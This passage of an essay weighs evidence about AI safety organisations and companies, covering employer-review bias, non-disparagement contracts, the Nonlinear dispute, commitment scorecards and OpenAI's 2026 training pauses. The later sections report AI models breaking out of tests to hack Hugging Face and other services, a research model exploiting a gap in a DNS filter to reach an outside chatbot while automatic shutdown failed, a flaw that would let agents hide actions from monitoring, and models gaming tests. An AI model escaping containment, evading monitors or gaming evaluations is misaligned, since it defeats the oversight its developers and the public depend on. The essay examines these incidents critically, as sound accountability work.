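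A later draft, *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*, also reports tests of ways to persuade more people to answer. Among people who could choose whether to give a rating, 67% did so when offered nothing extra. An extra 15 cents raised this to 84%, while an extra five cents made no difference. Asking people to consider how a review would help others raised it to 82%, though that increase could more easily be due to chance. With either the 15-cent payment or the request, voluntary ratings no longer differed detectably from compulsory ones. But with only about 50 people in each of its 12 groups, the experiment could not rule out a modest difference.

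The findings differ on the direction of the distortion. Unprompted Glassdoor reviews were slightly too favourable, while in the drafts the voluntary ratings in the experiment were too harsh. The abstract of the published article, *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Employer Reviews* (2021), instead describes them as more extreme. The researchers suggest that employers may encourage staff to praise them on Glassdoor, which no employer could do in the experiment.

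The research therefore shows that letting people choose whether to speak distorts the result, but not that the truth is always better than the reviews suggest. It also covers only people reviewing their current employers, whereas many critics of AI safety organisations are former staff or rejected applicants, who may be angrier and have less to lose.

In a smaller survey of 101 people, respondents correctly expected those with moderate experiences to post least, and thought that moderate reviews gave the truest picture. But knowing that moderate experiences are underreported doesn't tell a reader how far to adjust a particular employer's rating, or in which direction.

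### A participant's account of MIRI's workshop

Only a few applicants have described MIRI's hiring at length. One of them, a computer scientist from France, published *AIRCS Workshop* after MIRI turned him down for an internship. MIRI ran the workshop, AI Risk for Computer Scientists, with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. MIRI had paid him to take a two-day programming test, and he earned more in two hours than a doctoral student in France earns in a day. MIRI then paid for his five-night stay at the workshop in California.

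His main complaint was that the workshop was also a job interview. In one exercise, participants had to work on a personal problem. His biggest was that he needed a job, and the person teaching the exercise might have a say in whether he got one. In other exercises, he understood that he should be as honest as possible about his feelings, which is awkward in front of a prospective employer. He told the recruiter about this during a trip to the beach. Half a week after the workshop, the recruiter wrote that MIRI would not take his application further.

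In the replies to *AIRCS Workshop*, the recruiter confirmed that the event had settled the decision. He had guessed beforehand that the applicant knew too little about AI safety, but had thought him clever enough to be worth the risk. He believed that he warned applicants about the awkwardness and was unusually open with them. The applicant answered that he might have forgotten a warning, but that hearing the recruiter's guess before coming would have helped.

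The account is more useful than most complaints because its author explains how he might be biased. He wrote as much as he could before hearing the decision, and said the rejection probably affected the rest. He also praised the pay, the food and the staff's concern for participants, and hoped people would read the post as positive overall.

The replies also suggest that people with good experiences usually keep quiet. A programmer who had worked with MIRI for about 16 months, and had attended eight to ten of the workshops, wrote that he had enjoyed it very much. He had long read LessWrong without commenting until this post prompted him to reply. Another commenter thought most people at such events had a strongly positive experience, but gave no figures.

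MIRI may have had better evidence in its files. The applicant said that most of his remarks about the workshop were already in the feedback form he completed there. If every participant completed one, a published summary would have been much better evidence than a few posts. But he had to fill in the form before he knew whether he had the job, so other applicants may have been less frank.

### Contracts that forbid criticism

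Some people say nothing because they have signed an agreement not to. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

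Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to take back shares. His signature does not prove that he knew, since executives sometimes sign papers they have not read closely, but he was responsible for the policy either way. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual.

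Habryka then wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had also asked people to sign secret non-disparagement agreements. In July 2024 one of Anthropic's founders replied that the company had never tied such agreements to shares. But it had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had started removing these terms in June, that anyone who had signed one could say so, and that the company would not enforce one against anyone who raised safety concerns. This assurance did not clearly cover former employees who wanted to criticise something else, such as how managers treated staff.

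Such agreements change what outsiders can infer from silence. Suppose ten safety researchers leave a company and none criticises it. Suppose also that each would have a 20% chance of speaking publicly if the company were neglecting safety, and a 2% chance if it were not.

| | Chance that all ten are silent if the company neglects safety | Chance if it does not | Belief that it does not, starting from 50% |
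| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agreements | 11% | 82% | 88% |
| Agreements that make each person a tenth as likely to speak | 82% | 98% | 55% |

An outsider who did not know about the agreements would have been 88% confident when the evidence justified only 55%. A secret agreement is therefore worse than a public one, which at least lets people know to ignore the silence. A secret agreement also fails the onion test, because few people would guess that former staff who seem content are under contract not to complain.

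A few people knew about the non-disparagement clauses before the Vox story. Eight months earlier, in September 2023, *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (Ben Pace, 2023) mentioned in a footnote that OpenAI and Anthropic had employees sign them. Pace was arguing that former employees of a small charity had more reason to fear retaliation than those of any other organisation in the field. The clauses made him less sure of this, because he could not tell what people at the two companies would say if they were free to.

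Former employees' silence is better evidence once the company has released them, but it is still weaker than in the first row of the table, because they may need a reference or own shares that would lose value if people believed their criticism. Someone who speaks out when he expects to lose most of his family's wealth is almost certainly sincere, though he can still be wrong.

### Fear in a small field

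People who have signed nothing may still keep quiet to protect their prospects. In a field as small as AI safety, a researcher's former manager may know the people who will consider her next job or grant application. The AIRCS participant was fairly sure he would not get the internship and would have preferred to know, but he didn't ask because he thought asking would lower his chances. One commenter replied that he had often been to social events, run by several organisations, where people tried to ignore how much the event could affect their careers.

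Pace investigated Nonlinear, a charity that runs small projects in AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Two former employees told him they were afraid of its founders. One founder had told him she expected a policy under which she and her employees would not say bad things about each other. Pace also read some of her messages to one of the two employees as a veiled threat to end that employee's career.

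The charity's reply, *Nonlinear's Evidence* (2023), states that this woman had spent months spreading damaging falsehoods, and that the founder had only warned her that she would defend herself by telling her own side, which would end the woman's career. Even on this account, the woman had reason to think that speaking could damage her career, so her silence would have been poor evidence that she was content.

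Fear can silence an organisation's defenders too. Nonlinear says that many people offered support privately but were afraid to do so in public. Confidentiality can also prevent organisations from answering. The Centre for Effective Altruism's Community Health team handles complaints about people and groups in the movement. A manager on the team, replying to Pace's follow-up post, *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation*, said it sometimes sees an account it believes is wrong but can't correct it because someone has asked for confidentiality. Another commenter added that outsiders will seldom hear of a case the team handled well, since handling it well usually means keeping it private. The team had dealt with 19 cases of interpersonal harm in one year, and few outsiders could have named more than one or two.

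### Anonymous critics

In 2023 a group of anonymous critics published long assessments of two AI safety organisations, Redwood Research and Conjecture. They sent each organisation a draft before publication. Their post on Conjecture, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, includes the company's response.

Anonymity did little to weaken the criticism of Conjecture's research. The anonymous critics called the research low-quality, named particular posts, and compared them with other groups' work. Readers could look at the same posts and disagree without knowing who wrote the criticism. The critics also credited Conjecture with admitting several mistakes.

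The critics' charge that Conjecture had misrepresented itself to investors and governments was harder to judge. One researcher recalled hearing Conjecture's chief executive say he would tell investors that the company was very interested in making products, when its main focus was safety. For most of the rest, the critics gave no names, dates or details, because their sources had asked for confidentiality. They admitted that this made it difficult for Conjecture to answer. Sending Conjecture the draft could not help much, because it could not produce records of a meeting without knowing which meeting the critics meant.

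Anonymous sources are also hard to count. A reader of the Redwood critique couldn't tell whether the former employees it mentioned in several places were the same people. If they were, the later mentions add little evidence to the first. Critics can protect their sources and still state how many there are, and whether they saw the events or only heard about them.

### The investigation of Nonlinear

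Pace's investigation was much more detailed. He worked at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, and began asking questions after two of Nonlinear's staff applied to visit Lightcone's offices. He spoke to 10 to 15 people over about six months. He reported that the two former employees had depended heavily on the founders for money, housing and company, and had needed months to recover after leaving.

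Pace told readers at the start that he had mostly searched for negative information. He suggested that they imagine the worst credible material such a search would produce, and then ask whether his was worse. This is a sensible way to allow for selection, but hardly anyone has a basis for comparison, because nobody spends hundreds of hours looking for complaints about an ordinary charity. Becker points out in *Why include Drew?* that the method may also have hidden some bad experiences, since Pace had reason to leave out stories with little evidence.

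Three months later, Nonlinear disputed most of what Pace had reported, including these claims, in a long post with an appendix of about 200 pages.

| Pace's report | Nonlinear's reply | Evidence that could settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonlinear had had about seven staff and interns | It had had 21 employees | Contracts and payment records |
| One woman had a verbal agreement for pay worth about $75,000 a year, but received $1,000 a month plus living costs | A written contract and recorded interviews set out $1,000 a month plus living costs | The contract and recordings |
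| The two women could not live apart from the founders | One lived elsewhere for two of her four months as an employee | Testimony from people who stayed there |

Documents can settle claims like these, but not whether the work was miserable. Before Nonlinear published its reply, the woman in the second row wrote that she objected to having to negotiate for basic things, such as a lift to a medical appointment, and that her complaint was not really about having a contract or a salary.

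Nonlinear also stressed that only two of its 21 employees had complained. But by Pace's account, these two were the only ones who had lived and travelled with the founders. The low overall rate suggests that serious unhappiness was uncommon, but the fact that everyone who lived with the founders complained suggests that the arrangement itself was bad. The overall rate is more relevant to an applicant for a remote job, while these two employees' experience is more relevant to someone invited to move in with the founders.

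### Time to reply

The most thorough criticism of Pace's method is *Effective Aspersions* (TracingWoodgrains, 2023), by a pseudonymous writer with no connection to either side. It objects mainly to the timing. Lightcone's staff had spent close to 1,000 hours on the investigation but gave Nonlinear less than a week's notice of publication. Pace discussed the allegations with the founders for three hours, about 60 hours before the post appeared. The founders said many claims were false and asked for a week to assemble evidence, but Pace and Habryka refused. Two hours before publication, an acquaintance of the founders sent messages that contradicted one claim, and Lightcone decided it was too late to change the post.

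Habryka defended the refusal, saying that the sources feared retaliation and that Lightcone had agreed a publication date with them. The founders had also threatened to sue, which he took as an attempt at intimidation. He argued that the standard TracingWoodgrains wanted would have made publication impossible.

The two men agreed on an anonymised description of the dilemma, which TracingWoodgrains put to three journalists. Katie Herzog would have delayed publication. Jesse Singal thought the decision depended on whether the group could produce evidence, which he thought it should be able to do fairly quickly. Helen Lewis said the extra week was a judgement call, but that she would be wary of promising sources a publication date in advance. Herzog and Singal were TracingWoodgrains's employers, and the three answers support him less strongly than his essay suggests.

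Still, a week's delay seems minor after six months. The risk of retaliation was a good reason to keep the investigation quiet at first, but a weaker one by September. Pace's post shows that in a March conversation, one founder guessed which former employees had complained and spent much of the time attacking one of them. Pace could have shown the founders his specific claims several weeks before he planned to publish, and set the final date only after reading their evidence.

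Correcting a claim after publishing it is a poor substitute for getting it right first, because fewer people may notice or accept the correction. LessWrong's *Nonlinear (org)* lists Pace's post with a score of 323, Nonlinear's reply with 104 and TracingWoodgrains's criticism with 188. The scores come from readers' votes, so they measure approval rather than readership, and some voters may have read Nonlinear's reply and found it unconvincing. TracingWoodgrains later wrote that Lightcone had said it was working on a response to Nonlinear but had not produced one after almost a year and a half.

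### How certain an accuser should be

Pace is willing to publish a terrible accusation that he thinks has a 25% chance of being true, as long as he gives the figure. If his estimates are accurate, three out of four such accusations will be false. A careful reader can use the number, but a funder in a hurry may remember only the accusation. A low probability is a good reason to keep investigating, or to privately warn someone who is about to take a job, but a poor reason to publish.

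If people demand too much proof, mistreated employees will keep quiet, because few of them have recordings or hundreds of hours to spare. They need less proof if they claim less. Someone who can show that her pay arrived two months late should publish that, with the bank statement, and leave out rumours about the founders' earlier businesses. The organisation can then answer the claim, and readers don't have to decide whether everyone involved is a good person.

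Pace also paid each of the two women $5,000 of his own money after publication, for their courage and for the dozens of hours they spent helping him. He announced the payments in the post, so readers could take this into account. TracingWoodgrains notes that most large American newspapers forbid paying sources, because payment gives people a reason to supply what the journalist wants.

Paying people made the ratings in the employer-review experiment more representative, but everyone in a group received the same offer, whatever rating they gave. Pace paid only people who had accused Nonlinear. An investigator who wants to compensate people for their time should offer the same hourly rate to everyone he interviews, including satisfied employees and the accused, before he knows what they will say.

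### Asking every applicant

*An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes its author's failed attempt to move into the field. It advises readers not to base their own decision on his story, but to look for a good survey of people who had tried. The same advice applies to judging how an organisation treats applicants.

An independent researcher could email all 200 applicants in a hiring round once they knew the result and had less reason to flatter the employer. She could offer each a small payment and ask factual questions, such as whether staff had replied by the date they promised. Suppose the organisation treated four applicants badly. If all four answer, along with half of the other 196, the rate among respondents will be 3.9%. That is nearly double the true rate of 2%, but far closer to it than the two thirds estimated from public posts.

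Such a survey could easily miss something rare. If 120 of the 200 answer and the organisation seriously mistreated only one applicant, there is a 40% chance that this applicant did not reply. People who are most afraid of the organisation may be the least likely to answer, even if the researcher promises to keep their names secret. The survey would also miss anyone who decided not to apply because of what a friend had said.

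A survey of applicants would also be a poor way to detect deception, because applicants can report only what they know. It could have shown how many people MIRI told to wait in 2020 and how many of them heard back, but not whether the recruiter believed what he told them about the pandemic. If he had successfully misled them, most would have said they were satisfied with the explanation.

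## Checking public promises against the record

Anyone can compare a company's published promises with what its managers then did, whereas applicants can't tell whether a recruiter believed what he told them about a pandemic. The comparison is still difficult because many of the promises are vague and most of the evidence about whether managers kept them comes from the companies themselves.

### Turning promises into points

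In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined them that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to search their models for dangerous abilities, to report what the models could and couldn't do, and to protect the models' weights, the numbers learned in training that would let a thief run a copy. The White House set no penalties for breaking the commitments and appointed nobody to check whether the companies kept them.

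Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase copied from the original text, and gave every company one point or none on each. Two researchers each made all 480 scoring decisions separately, citing a source for each, and the whole group settled their disagreements. They counted only material the companies themselves published by the end of 2024, not leaks or news reports.

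OpenAI came first with 25 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored nothing. (One passage of the study gives this average as 22.9%, but that is impossible if only five companies scored and none got more than two of the three points.)

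These figures involve a good deal of judgement. In the seventh commitment, for example, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with misuse of a product. "Empowering" is too vague to score directly, so Wang and colleagues set two tests. The company had to identify such a team publicly, and its documents had to indicate that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection passed, by making the team's assessment part of preparing a model for launch and by authorising staff to use a full range of tools against malicious users. The other 14 companies, including OpenAI, did not get the point.

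Other researchers could reasonably have set an easier or harder test. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions (76%). This is not especially high, since two people who each awarded half the points at random would agree on 50%. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

### What the score measures

A company that takes a precaution but doesn't publish it scores zero, the same as a company that does nothing. If a company kept its weights on isolated machines that only six people could reach but never mentioned this, it would score zero on protecting weights. Another company could get full marks for publishing an impressive page about security that its staff ignore.

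Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They point out that the companies promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting, so a zero on any other commitment does not mean a broken promise. Some secrecy about security is also prudent, although for each of the three indicators on weights, at least one company had published something.

Scores can also be too high. The researchers gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did other things that worked against it. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting sexual exploitation there. The average score for watermarking, which helps people recognise AI-made images and sound, was 92%, partly because companies without image or sound models got the points automatically. All 16 companies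 got a point for describing what their models can do, although they would have done this anyway to sell the models.

The scores also don't measure what the commitments changed, because a signatory can score well by continuing what it already did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but the researchers suspect that the early signatories already worked in ways that fitted the commitments.

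Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish how they are meeting each commitment, in a form that others can verify. Anthropic does the first part. Its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) lists its precautions by subject and names the voluntary agreements each one relates to. One listed precaution is an anonymous channel that staff can use to report suspected breaches of the RSP. An entry like this would earn a point in many scorecards, but it would be more useful if it also gave how many reports staff had made and what managers did about them.

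### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. All the companies did worst on existential safety, where the reviewers thought existing precautions would not stop a sufficiently capable system from escaping human control.

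The reviewers could use press reports as well as the companies' own documents. The institute also sent each company a survey in which managers could describe things they had not published. Five of the nine companies completed it. The three that failed were among the four that did not reply, so readers can't tell from their grades whether these companies do less than the others or only disclose less.

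Another difference from Wang and colleagues is that the panel judged whether a company's precautions are good enough. A company that kept its word could therefore fail if it had promised little, and dropping a large promise did not rule out first place. The panel's judgement depends partly on how dangerous the reviewers think AI is, and Axios notes that several of them are prominent researchers and advocates with serious concerns about it. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release open-weight models, whose customers can add their own safeguards. The objection is reasonable, but Mistral could have raised it in the survey.

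The panel's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause development if their models reached specified danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts". Readers can check this finding by comparing the old and new policies, even if they think the reviewers are too pessimistic about AI. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of the RSP fits the description, whether or not it was wise.

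### A promise with a number in it

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company pledged 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work. AI researchers can do little without computing power and compete for it inside their companies. The announcement also invited researchers to apply for jobs, so some may have joined partly because of the pledge.

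In May 2024 both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. A few days later Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests. Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike made a similar complaint under his own name. OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing the team's computing usage, but does not seem to have done so.

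The pledge was less precise than it looked. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It would then have owed the team 20 units over four years, or five a year if spread evenly. If the company used 100 units in the first year, the team's share would have been 5%, and it would have shrunk each year as the company grew. A researcher who had heard "20% of OpenAI's computing power" would have expected 20 units in the first year rather than five.

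OpenAI's managers could also have said in 2024 that they had three years left to keep the pledge, but they would then have had to explain who would receive the computing power, since the team no longer existed. On the available evidence, OpenAI probably broke the spirit of the pledge, but the wording makes it hard to prove that it violated the literal terms.

The resignations and Fortune's report both fell within the period that Wang and colleagues covered, but their rules excluded news reports, so neither counted against OpenAI. The company received its point for advancing AI safety research and ranked first.

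### What OpenAI had promised to do about a Critical model

OpenAI has also promised to stop work in certain circumstances, and in August 2026 it came close enough to those circumstances for outsiders to see what the promise meant. Its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for three kinds of dangerous ability. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal.

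If a model reaches that threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this requires the company to stop only until its staff have written the standard. Elsewhere the framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk while development continues. A group of OpenAI leaders advises on whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The company's top executives decide, and a board committee oversees them.

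Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, noticed this weakness when the framework appeared. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* he praised its clearer structure, but objected that the sections on safeguards did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that they worked, so that it "isn't much of a commitment". The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges doing so, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more careful than the other company.

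### The pause in August

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services. What OpenAI halted over the next three months, and when it restarted, is as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| After the July hack | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | It can't rule out that a new model, Astra, is Critical, and pauses Astra work that lacks new security controls |
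| 18 August | It announces the two-week pause and says that its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
| 1 September | It rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards good enough for release |
| 20 September | A research model escapes from a restricted environment |
| 25 September | It announces a second pause |
| 1 October | It resumes training |
| 23 October | It discloses that it has resumed |

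The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results, on the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it used the time to strengthen its research systems, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. Forlini reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety.

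OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates this pause to the aftermath of the Hugging Face hack, in which Astra played no part. The rule about Critical models did not prompt the pause. It became relevant on 7 August, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI listed new controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. It paused only the Astra work that did not yet have these controls.

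Whether this met the rule depends on how the rule is read. If the list of controls counts as the standard that OpenAI had to specify, the duty to halt all development ended almost as soon as it began, and the company did rather more than the rule required. If the rule called for a complete standard for Critical models, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had one. The company could also argue that the rule did not yet apply, because it had only failed to rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, in the same post where it judged the safeguards sufficient.

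So an outsider can't fairly accuse OpenAI of breaking the rule or confirm that the company kept it. OpenAI deserves some credit for acting on preliminary evidence. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of such concerns.

OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the document on 18 August, when it suspected that Astra had become Critical. OpenAI's forecast was wrong, though it had not promised to finish the update in time. As a result, it was changing its rules while deciding how they applied to its most valuable new model.

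Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic's models had also got into outside systems during tests, after staff accidentally gave them internet access. A company with better safeguards needs fewer pauses, so ranking companies by their pauses, which would have put OpenAI ahead, can mislead. Both companies were also judging their own safeguards. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign. She argued that slowing down should mean taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not waiting for a fixed period.

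### The pause in September

The new safeguards failed in one respect. On 20 September, three weeks after OpenAI restarted its large run, a research model found a gap in the filter on internet address lookups and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the details from OpenAI's incident report. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

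In August OpenAI had set itself two targets for such cases. The first was to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The second was to pause the activity if the alert suggested a breach of a critical security boundary and staff could not show within another 30 minutes that it was false. OpenAI met the first target easily but, if an escape to the internet counts as such a breach, missed the second by about two hours. This looks like a competence failure, and outsiders know about it because OpenAI published both the targets and the timings. The incident is a more informative test of a promise than most of the 480 decisions in the White House study.

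OpenAI then stopped training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools. Condon (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was the company's second halt in three months. OpenAI told him that it would resume "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future. Outsiders can't observe confidence, but in the incident report OpenAI promised more specifically to validate its fixes and attack its own systems in further tests before resuming.

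Training resumed on 1 October, six days after the announcement. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed this only on 23 October. For those three weeks, a legislator who had read about the pause could reasonably have thought it was still in effect. A company that announces a pause should announce its end just as promptly, since people may act on the belief that training has stopped.

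Some independent evidence suggests that staff used the six days well. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions and a public record of the flaw. Other parts of the account still depend on OpenAI's word. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

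### What the pauses cost

In August OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate doesn't include the pause, and it is small compared with OpenAI's revenue. The Chinese business newspaper Yicai reported second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion (Liu, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*), which is about $15 million every five hours.

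The main drawback of a pause is delay. Liu reports that Altman still expected new models soon but thought the pause would delay later ones. OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra, which it described as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. The pauses may therefore have set OpenAI back considerably, but there is no sign yet that they lost it an important product or customer.

The new monitoring is a more lasting expense. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. If OpenAI monitors half of that work, its total bill for running models rises by 10%, and a competitor without such monitoring can do more for the same money. If there were evidence that OpenAI was still paying for the monitoring a year later, after the hack had been forgotten, that would count for more than two weeks' restraint in the middle of a scandal.

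Pausing also had advantages for OpenAI, so leaders who cared only about money might well have paused too. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the company was making a legitimate effort, but added that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already gone. By late September, the Senate was investigating the hack, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI regards sales of AI for defending against hackers as a critical source of revenue, so warning that Astra was dangerously good at hacking also advertised what the company had to sell.

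### A safety pause or a failing run

According to Liu, critics online in August raised a more basic doubt about whether safety would become the standard excuse for a poor training run. Managers sometimes stop a run for ordinary reasons, such as a model that has stopped improving or a fault that has spoiled weeks of work, and outsiders can hardly tell this from a pause for safety. Announcing a safety pause also sounds much better than admitting that the model isn't improving, particularly when investors are disappointed, as Liu says some of OpenAI's were by its slow growth.

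Both explanations can also be true. A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks will be worse at real work and harder to control, so a manager could have both commercial and safety reasons for stopping a training run.

Safety is the more likely reason for both of OpenAI's pauses, and what it halted is some evidence for this. In September it stopped evaluations and tool use for all its most capable models, which would not have rescued one bad run. After the July hack, it stopped models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. These steps make sense as responses to an escape but would be odd ways to hide a disappointing result. Astra's success is weaker evidence, because the large run that OpenAI held back in August was for later versions of Astra. The reason for the September pause is less certain, because OpenAI abandoned that run and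 planned a new one with changes to its training, which managers would also do if the model had been turning out badly.

A company could reduce the doubt by keeping a few records and letting someone see them.

| Record | If safety caused the pause | If poor results caused it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training results before the pause | The model was improving as expected | Progress had stalled |
| Dates of the alert and the decision | The decision soon followed a security alert | The decision followed a bad result, with an older alert as the excuse |
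| Conditions for restarting | Staff wrote them down at the start, and they concern safeguards | Staff wrote them later, or they concern performance |
| Changes at the restart | Mainly new controls and safety training | Mainly changes meant to make the model more capable |

Managers can publish the dates and conditions without helping competitors, and OpenAI came fairly close to doing so in September. Training results are more sensitive, because competitors could learn from them what works. But a company could share them in confidence with an outside reviewer, who would publish only whether the model had been improving as expected when the pause began. OpenAI does not appear to have done this for either pause.

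### Why the record contains few real tests

Outsiders have had little reason to ask for such records, because AI companies have seldom had to choose between a safety promise and a large amount of money. Describing a model's abilities or joining a forum for sharing information costs almost nothing, and all 16 companies in the White House study got the points for both. A promise to pause also costs nothing while models are far from the threshold that would trigger it. Promises to pause began to get expensive as models approached the thresholds, and by July 2026 four of the leading companies had weakened or removed theirs.

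Withdrawing a promise before it comes due makes a company's record look better than it should. Suppose a company makes 19 promises that are easy to keep and one that is hard, then withdraws the hard one a month before it has to act on it. Someone who checks only the promises still in force will find that the company kept all 19. A fair scorecard would still list the withdrawn promise, with the date of withdrawal and the amount of notice the company gave. The White House commitments are easier to check in this respect because the government published the text and no company could revise it alone.

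The Superalignment pledge required OpenAI, from the start, to give up chips it could have used for its products, and by Fortune's account the company did not keep it. OpenAI did better in August and September 2026, when it gave up some training time, but this was during a public scandal, and the longest halt whose length it has disclosed lasted two weeks.

A harder test would be a promise that required a company to hold back a finished model for months while a competitor sold a similar one, with no recent accident to make restraint popular. Anthropic came closest to this in 2022, when it held back the first Claude, but no published promise required it to.

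## Outside checks and legal penalties for false statements

AI companies have rarely had to keep an expensive safety promise, so an outsider might prefer not to rely on their promises at all. A house buyer doesn't have to decide whether the seller is honest about floods in the cellar, because she can hire a surveyor and pull out of the sale if he finds damp. Many people would like to treat AI companies the same way, by sending in inspectors and ignoring what executives say about themselves.

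A surveyor helps a house buyer only if floods leave marks he can find, he isn't a friend of the seller, and she can still pull out after reading his report. An inspection of an AI company also depends on several steps. Suppose the inspector has an 80% chance of finding a serious problem and an 80% chance of reporting it if he does, and there is then a 50% chance that someone with power acts on the report. The inspection would lead to action only 32% of the time.

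### What an inspector can check

An inspector could check whether Anthropic is observing the 14-day wait that Amodei promised for new models by comparing two dates. It is much harder to check a claim that a model is safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and a model may score well on a test only because training taught it to game the test. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature.

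METR faced this difficulty when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too.

An inspector can therefore often establish what happened but has to use judgement about how dangerous it was. A legislator who accepts his judgement is trusting him instead of the company. That may be an improvement, because he has less to gain from the model's release, but she now has to ask the same questions about him. For example, METR's *Updates* records two security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, and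 most outsiders have to take its word for that.

### METR inside Anthropic

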